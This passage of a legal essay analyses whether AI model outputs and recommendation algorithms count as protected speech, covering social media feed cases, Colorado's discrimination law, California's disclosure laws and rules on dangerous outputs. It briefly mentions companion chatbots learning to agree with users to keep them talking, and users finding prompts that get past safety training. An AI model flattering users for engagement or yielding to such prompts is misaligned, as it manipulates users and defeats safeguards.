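Barrett's question has influenced lawsuits about social media more than lawsuits about chatbots. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit considered SB 976, a California law that stops platforms from showing children personalised feeds without a parent's consent. Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, wrote for the court that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it "implements human editorial directions", and that one that only gives users what they seem to want "probably is not expressive". The court needed evidence about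 each company's algorithm to judge how expressive it was, so it left this part of the law in force.

State judges have reasoned similarly about TikTok. Zhao, in *TikTok After Moody*, counts at least ten attorneys general who defeated TikTok's requests to dismiss their lawsuits. Some judges relied on other grounds, such as the company's alleged misrepresentations, but judges in New York, Illinois and North Carolina relied on the question *Moody* had left open. The New York judge said the state was targeting the user's editorial choices, not necessarily TikTok's.

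Zhao suggests looking at an algorithm's inputs and the goal it is designed to maximise. Illinois alleges that TikTok's system uses only people's past interactions with videos, ignores the videos' subject matter, and is designed to maximise engagement. Zhao argues that, on those facts, no one at TikTok has conveyed a preference about content. The legal scholar Jack Balkin objects that people chose engagement as the goal, so the algorithm still serves human purposes. Zhao answers that this reasoning would protect even a feed in reverse chronological order if its designer said its message was that newer posts are more relevant.

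Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own challenges to the California law, with detailed evidence about their systems, but failed to win preliminary injunctions in San Jose. Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, distinguished blocking posts from recommending them. When a platform bans nudity or hate speech, people have made a judgment about content. When it ranks the remaining posts by predicting what a user will like, comment on or watch to the end, it is holding up "a mirror". If a child gets a series of cat videos, Judge Davila wrote, it is not because the company's leaders think cats are good.

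The companies said people had designed and supervised the ranking systems. Davila replied that human involvement can't make a message expressive if it wasn't already. He also rejected their argument about users' right to receive information, partly because children could still search for the same videos.

Calvert's *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026) called the ruling a blow to the platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticised the court for building on a question that Barrett had raised but not explored. The ruling is preliminary, and the companies have appealed. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported in August that Davila had refused to suspend enforcement in the meantime.

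Davila's distinction would also divide a chatbot's behaviour. A refusal based on a written policy looks like blocking, because people at the company decided what to exclude. A companion chatbot that learns to agree with users to keep them talking looks more like the mirror. Many ordinary answers fit neither description. A model explaining the causes of the First World War, for example, may not be carrying out a company policy or reflecting the user's tastes.

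The reasoning about users' rights also applies poorly to AI models. A child whose feed changes can still search for a video, but if a law bars a model from giving a certain answer, users have no similar way to get that answer from it.

### How closely models follow their developers' rules

Much of this dispute depends on how far a developer's choices determine the model's output. If models reliably follow detailed instructions, their answers look more like the work of an editor. If they often fail to follow them, Salib's comparison with children becomes more plausible.

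In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow the rules their developers publish. They took more than 100 statements from those rules, generated prompts to test each one, and used AI models to judge the answers. Across 16 models from six developers, they found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. This suggests that developers have substantial but incomplete control over what their models say, although AI judges make mistakes.

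Developers have less control over what a model says when their own rules conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve leading models on scenarios that forced a choice between two reasonable principles. The models' responses differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and the researchers traced many of these disagreements to contradictions or vague wording in the written rules. In those cases a company could hardly say that its rules had settled the answer, even if its training had influenced it.

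Neither study measures exactly what a court would need to know. A model might follow a rule because most of its training text already fit that rule, in which case the developer's instruction changed nothing. And a rule such as "be balanced" determines almost none of the words in an answer. Evidence that a specific instruction changed the answers would help a developer more than a high overall compliance score.

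### The cost of winning

A company that proves its AI model's answers are the company's own speech may find it harder to avoid paying damages for the harm they cause. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, shields websites from liability as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, but not from liability for their own speech.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, applied that distinction in *Anderson v. TikTok* in August 2024, weeks after *Moody*. A ten-year-old girl had died after attempting a dangerous challenge in a video that TikTok recommended to her, and her mother sued. The court reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech because *Moody* indicated that a platform's curation is its own expression. It therefore held that Section 230 did not block the mother's claims about the recommendations.

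*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a commentary from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the expected trade-off, in which a platform that loses Section 230 protection for its own contribution should gain First Amendment protection for it. The San Jose ruling casts doubt on that, because a court could decide that a recommendation is the company's own conduct but is not expressive, which might leave platforms with neither defence. Zhao recounts that in June 2026, after a jury had found Meta's and Google's platforms defective, a Los Angeles judge refused the companies a new trial and rejected their Section 230 defence because the verdict concerned design features.

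AI developers probably have less to lose than platforms by claiming their models' output as their own expression. Section 230 does not cover material that a company helped to create, even in part, and a chatbot generates its own answers, so few developers can count on the immunity. Still, a company that argues in one case that its model's answers express its editorial judgment will have trouble arguing in another that it had nothing to do with them. Character Technologies avoided that problem in *Garcia* by relying on its users' right to hear the characters' words, without claiming those words as its own.

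## Which government mandates would survive

Whether a mandate survives depends at least as much on the type of mandate as on whether courts treat aligning a model as protected editing. If courts accept that claim, few AI laws would fall automatically, since judges would still ask what each law requires and why. If courts reject it, developers could still win some cases, because users have their own rights and a company's public statements about its model are plainly speech.

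### Orders to change what a model says

An output mandate, a law that requires a model's output to include, omit or change something, is most vulnerable when it concerns politics. If a state ordered every chatbot to give both sides of the abortion debate, a developer with First Amendment protection would almost certainly win a challenge to the order. The order would be content-based, and under *Moody* a state cannot justify it by an interest in ideological balance, even under intermediate scrutiny.

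Without that protection, the state would have more power to impose mandates, though perhaps not enough. Salib bases his weaker protection for listeners mainly on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Supreme Court accepted that the academics had an interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal because the government had given a legitimate reason.

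Salib is not sure that this ruling would allow viewpoint-based laws outside immigration and national security. He calls it especially pernicious to "systematically warp" what people can hear on a topic for the sake of political orthodoxy. A law that required every chatbot to have a political slant might therefore fail even if he is right that a chatbot's output is not the speech of anyone with speech rights.

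### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado's SB 24-205, which xAI challenged in April 2026, is a harder case because it concerned decisions about people. It applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, schooling, health care and similar matters. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavoured someone because of race, sex, age or another protected trait. Each violation could cost $20,000.

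xAI said the act would force it to alter Grok to fit the state's opinions. Compliance might mean reweighting the training data or adding guardrails, according to a summary of the complaint in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). xAI called the act viewpoint-based because of one exception. A company could use AI to expand its pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". In xAI's view, Colorado had banned the differential treatment it disliked and permitted the kind it favoured.

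Colorado's best reply is that the act regulated discriminatory decisions, not opinions about discrimination. The Supreme Court wrote in 2006 that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a law about speech. The exception can be defended in the same way, because it let companies recruit more widely but did not favour models whose output praised diversity over models whose output criticised it.

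The strength of this reply depends on how people use the model. If a bank has Grok score loan applications and the scores disfavour Black applicants, a court could treat the scores as conduct because they are part of the bank's decision. If a student asks Grok whether affirmative action is fair, no loan or job is at stake, so the act would not have applied.

Asking Grok to summarise a job candidate's social media posts for a recruiter is an intermediate case. xAI lists this among Grok's uses, and Colorado's act covered "any content" about a person that serves as a basis for an important decision. If complying with the act changed what the summary said, the state would be regulating text, and a developer protected by the First Amendment would have a serious as-applied claim. Colorado could argue that preventing discrimination is a compelling interest, but it would have difficulty showing narrow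 tailoring because a general duty of "reasonable care" does little to specify which words must change. xAI would have had more trouble getting the whole act struck down, because scoring and ranking people probably account for much of what it covered.

If developers have no protection for their models' output, most of this claim fails. xAI's other claims would remain, including that the act was too vague and that it regulated business outside Colorado.

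The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, 2026, but its complaint relied only on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The department argued that a developer who can be held liable on "statistics alone" will adjust its model by race or sex to even out the results. When people compete for a fixed number of jobs or places, helping one group that way means discriminating against another. The department also objected that the diversity exception authorised intentional discrimination. The exception seems to fit an equal protection claim better than a speech claim, since it allows a company to treat people differently and does not require anyone to express a view.

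No court decided these questions before Colorado replaced the act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that both sides and the Justice Department had asked for a pause because the legislature might change the act. On April 27 a magistrate judge barred enforcement until the court ruled on a new motion from xAI. He gave the company 28 days to file that motion, counted from the passage of a replacement law or the publication of final regulations.

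The legislature passed the replacement, SB 26-189, in May. The new law removed the duty of care, the required risk management programmes and impact assessments, and the reports to the attorney general, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Companies must still tell people when they have used automated technology to make an important decision about them. People who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate personal data and sometimes ask a human to reconsider. These duties don't require changes to the model's answers, so they would probably survive even if developers had full protection.

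EPIC, a privacy group, thought the changes might make some or all of xAI's claims moot. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the suit was still pending in October, while the attorney general prepared rules for the new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws singled out the old act in July, after its repeal.

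### Limits on topics and users

Some states restrict what chatbots may discuss or who may use them. Illinois, for example, banned AI therapy in 2025. If a chatbot's advice is protected speech, a state can't save such a ban by calling the advice professional conduct. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court held that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, as applied to a counsellor's talk therapy, regulated speech by viewpoint, and that the lower courts had used too lenient a test. A ban on all AI therapy favours no viewpoint, so it is easier to defend than Colorado's law, but it is still content-based. A rule against chatbots claiming to be licensed therapists would be safer, since states may punish misleading commercial claims. A complete ban on companion chatbots for minors would have to overcome the 2011 ruling on violent video games, which recognised that children have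 speech rights. Narrower rules have better prospects. Examples include Connecticut's child protections for companion chatbots, which become enforceable in January 2027, and a California requirement that Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* describes, for guardrails against teen suicide and self-harm. If chatbot output is not speech, as Judge Conway suspected in *Garcia*, states could probably impose even complete bans.

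### Required disclosures

A disclosure law requires the company itself to speak, so it raises a First Amendment question whether or not a chatbot's answers are anyone's speech. Salib's theory that those answers are not protected speech therefore would not help a state defend such a law.

California's AB 2013 has required developers to post summaries of their training data since January 1, 2026. The law lists 12 topics that the summaries must cover (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). For example, developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets and say how much data they used, when they collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law covers models released since January 2022. It does not expressly require developers to list individual works.

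xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. Its competitors did not sue. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries by January, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, described OpenAI's as particularly general. If California accepts summaries like that one, xAI will struggle to show that the law exposes its secrets.

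The case went to Judge Jesus Bernal in the federal trial court for central California. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains his reasoning. Ninth Circuit precedent applies strict scrutiny to a required public disclosure unless it is commercial speech. Bernal thought the summaries probably were commercial, because they help people compare models on the market. xAI argued that the state's real aim was to eliminate bias in training data, citing a legislative analysis that mentioned bias. Bernal replied that the remark came from a supporter's testimony, and that nothing in the law requires developers to discuss bias or is meant to influence a model's answers.

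He then had to choose between Zauderer review and intermediate scrutiny. He seemed inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, which would have favoured Zauderer. But the Supreme Court has used that test mainly for misleading advertising, so he applied intermediate scrutiny and found it too early to tell whether California had demanded more than it needed.

Bernal denied the injunction in March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he wrote that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He also said that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed. For instance, the company could still produce evidence that a less detailed summary would serve consumers just as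 well.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal over California's data disclosure law on November 18. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. California wants a more lenient test and calls the summaries the law requires "classic commercial speech" in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force.

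Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that supporters of other transparency laws fear a broad ruling for xAI could threaten California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, explain how they assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents, and the RAISE Act has similar requirements. A spokesperson for one group that supports California thought xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". But even a ruling for California would give companies a stronger basis for suing than they would have under Zauderer if it kept intermediate scrutiny.

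The Ninth Circuit's earlier cases suggest that some parts of SB 53 might survive a challenge and others might not. In 2019 the court upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers that carrying phones in their pockets might expose them to radiation above federal guidelines. It later blocked a law that made social media companies report on how they handled topics such as hate speech and racism, and another that made online services assess the risks their products posed to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold see a possible line between facts about how a product works and judgments about the harm it does. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* describes a decision that partly fits this pattern. In November 2026 the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but blocked it from requiring reports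 on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

On this view, a duty to publish a safety framework that the company already uses should be relatively safe. When the Ninth Circuit blocked the social media reports, it suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. Incident reports are also mostly factual. The riskiest part of SB 53 is the requirement to assess catastrophic risks, which resembles the blocked reports on risks to children. California can reply that the dangers of biological weapons are not a political controversy like racism. But the Ninth Circuit has rejected cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk, and experts also disagree about whether people could lose control of advanced AI.

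A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind courts in New York. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has applied Zauderer outside misleading advertising since 2001, when it upheld Vermont's labels for products containing mercury. The RAISE Act may therefore be more likely to survive than SB 53, even though the two laws have similar requirements.

### Rules on dangerous outputs

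Salib mainly fears that free-speech protection would defeat AI safety laws. Nobody can inspect a model's weights to confirm that it is safe, so he thinks regulators must test its answers and impose consequences for dangerous ones. They would also need a margin for error, because users find prompts that get around a model's safety training. If a model gives instructions for making tear gas or rat poison, someone may be able to find a prompt that gets instructions for VX, a nerve agent. Salib would therefore let the law impose consequences for the less dangerous answers too.

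He thinks a ban on VX instructions alone might survive strict scrutiny, but a ban that also covered rat poison might not be narrowly tailored. The *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) test for speech that encourages crime could be even harder to meet, because the government must show that the speaker meant to cause imminent lawless action and was likely to do so. A developer usually intends the opposite, and a safety law is meant to work long before any attack is imminent.

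Courts have been more willing to regulate what software does than this argument suggests. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny to a ban on distributing the program, and upheld the ban, because it targeted the program's function. The same reasoning should cover an AI agent that breaks into a power company's network, because the text it generates to do so is a series of commands to other computers.

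Instructions meant for a person are harder to treat as purely functional, since they also inform the reader. But the government sometimes wins even under strict review. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to terrorist groups, even when it was meant to support peaceful aims.

A legislature could also get much of Salib's safety margin without banning less dangerous answers. It could treat a model's instructions for making rat poison as evidence of weak safeguards, then require the developer to strengthen its protection against the nerve agent VX. The developer might also block some harmless chemistry, but the law would penalise only the failure to guard against VX.

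If outputs are unprotected, the state would not need to draft its rules so carefully. Salib would then rely on cases such as *City of Renton* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let a city restrict where adult cinemas could operate because the city was trying to prevent crime, not suppress ideas. On this view, a state could for similar reasons forbid answers that help someone build a weapon, although Salib would still leave general chemistry alone. He is less confident about a ban on racist outputs, which would single out a viewpoint, and advises lawmakers to prohibit all threats instead.

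Minnesota's HF 1606 prohibits AI "nudification", which adds realistic intimate body parts to an image that did not show them. Each violation carries a $500,000 penalty. xAI sued in July 2026, calling the law overbroad and content-based. AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, records that the court refused an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, and the company appealed the same day.

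Minnesota has a helpful precedent. In 2020 the state's supreme court applied strict scrutiny and upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent. But that law punished the person who shared the image, not the company that made the tool.

### Security, testing and release

Many safety rules do not concern a model's answers. A law could require a developer to protect its weights from theft, control which employees can copy them, or keep the ability to shut a model down. None of these duties changes a message, so they should survive under either theory of AI output.

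Testing rules would usually survive too, because a state can make a company test a model for dangerous abilities without dictating what the model should say. If the law also makes the company publish the results, that part is a disclosure requirement. If the law bars release until the model's answers change, it is an output mandate.

Requiring a licence to release a model raises a further problem, because courts are especially suspicious of laws that make speakers get permission first. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to limits on release because he regards the weights as pure speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the weights are probably unprotected and that courts would probably permit licensing even if the weights were protected. They think a scheme that let the government classify AI research and forbid its publication would be much harder to defend, because the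 government would have to show that the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

A licensing requirement for AI models could plausibly survive if the agency applies clear safety criteria and decides quickly, and if developers can promptly appeal to a court. The Supreme Court has required similar safeguards from film censors since 1965. A requirement that depended on the political content of a model's output would fail even with those safeguards.

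### Government purchasing conditions

In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. If Congress imposed the same rule on every chatbot sold in the United States, a developer whose design choices are protected editorial judgment could use *Moody* to defeat it in court.

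The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, because it is choosing a tool for its own work and a developer that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. An agency that needs neutral summaries of public comments can insist on a model that writes them.

The government's freedom to set terms for the AI it buys has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court considered a law that funded groups fighting AIDS abroad only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that Congress could decide which programmes its money paid for but could not make the groups profess the government's belief as their own. By the same reasoning, an agency can specify how the model it buys should behave but probably can't require the company to change the version it sells to the public. A company might change both versions anyway to save money, in which case the government's purchasing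 terms would affect the public version without legally requiring the change.

The government also may not use contracts to punish critics. In 1996, in a case about a rubbish collector who had criticised county officials, the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work because of their opinions. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was free to buy a model without the company's restrictions, but labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk did more than end a purchase. If officials applied the label because of what Anthropic's leaders had said in public, the company would have a First Amendment claim even if nothing Claude writes is protected.
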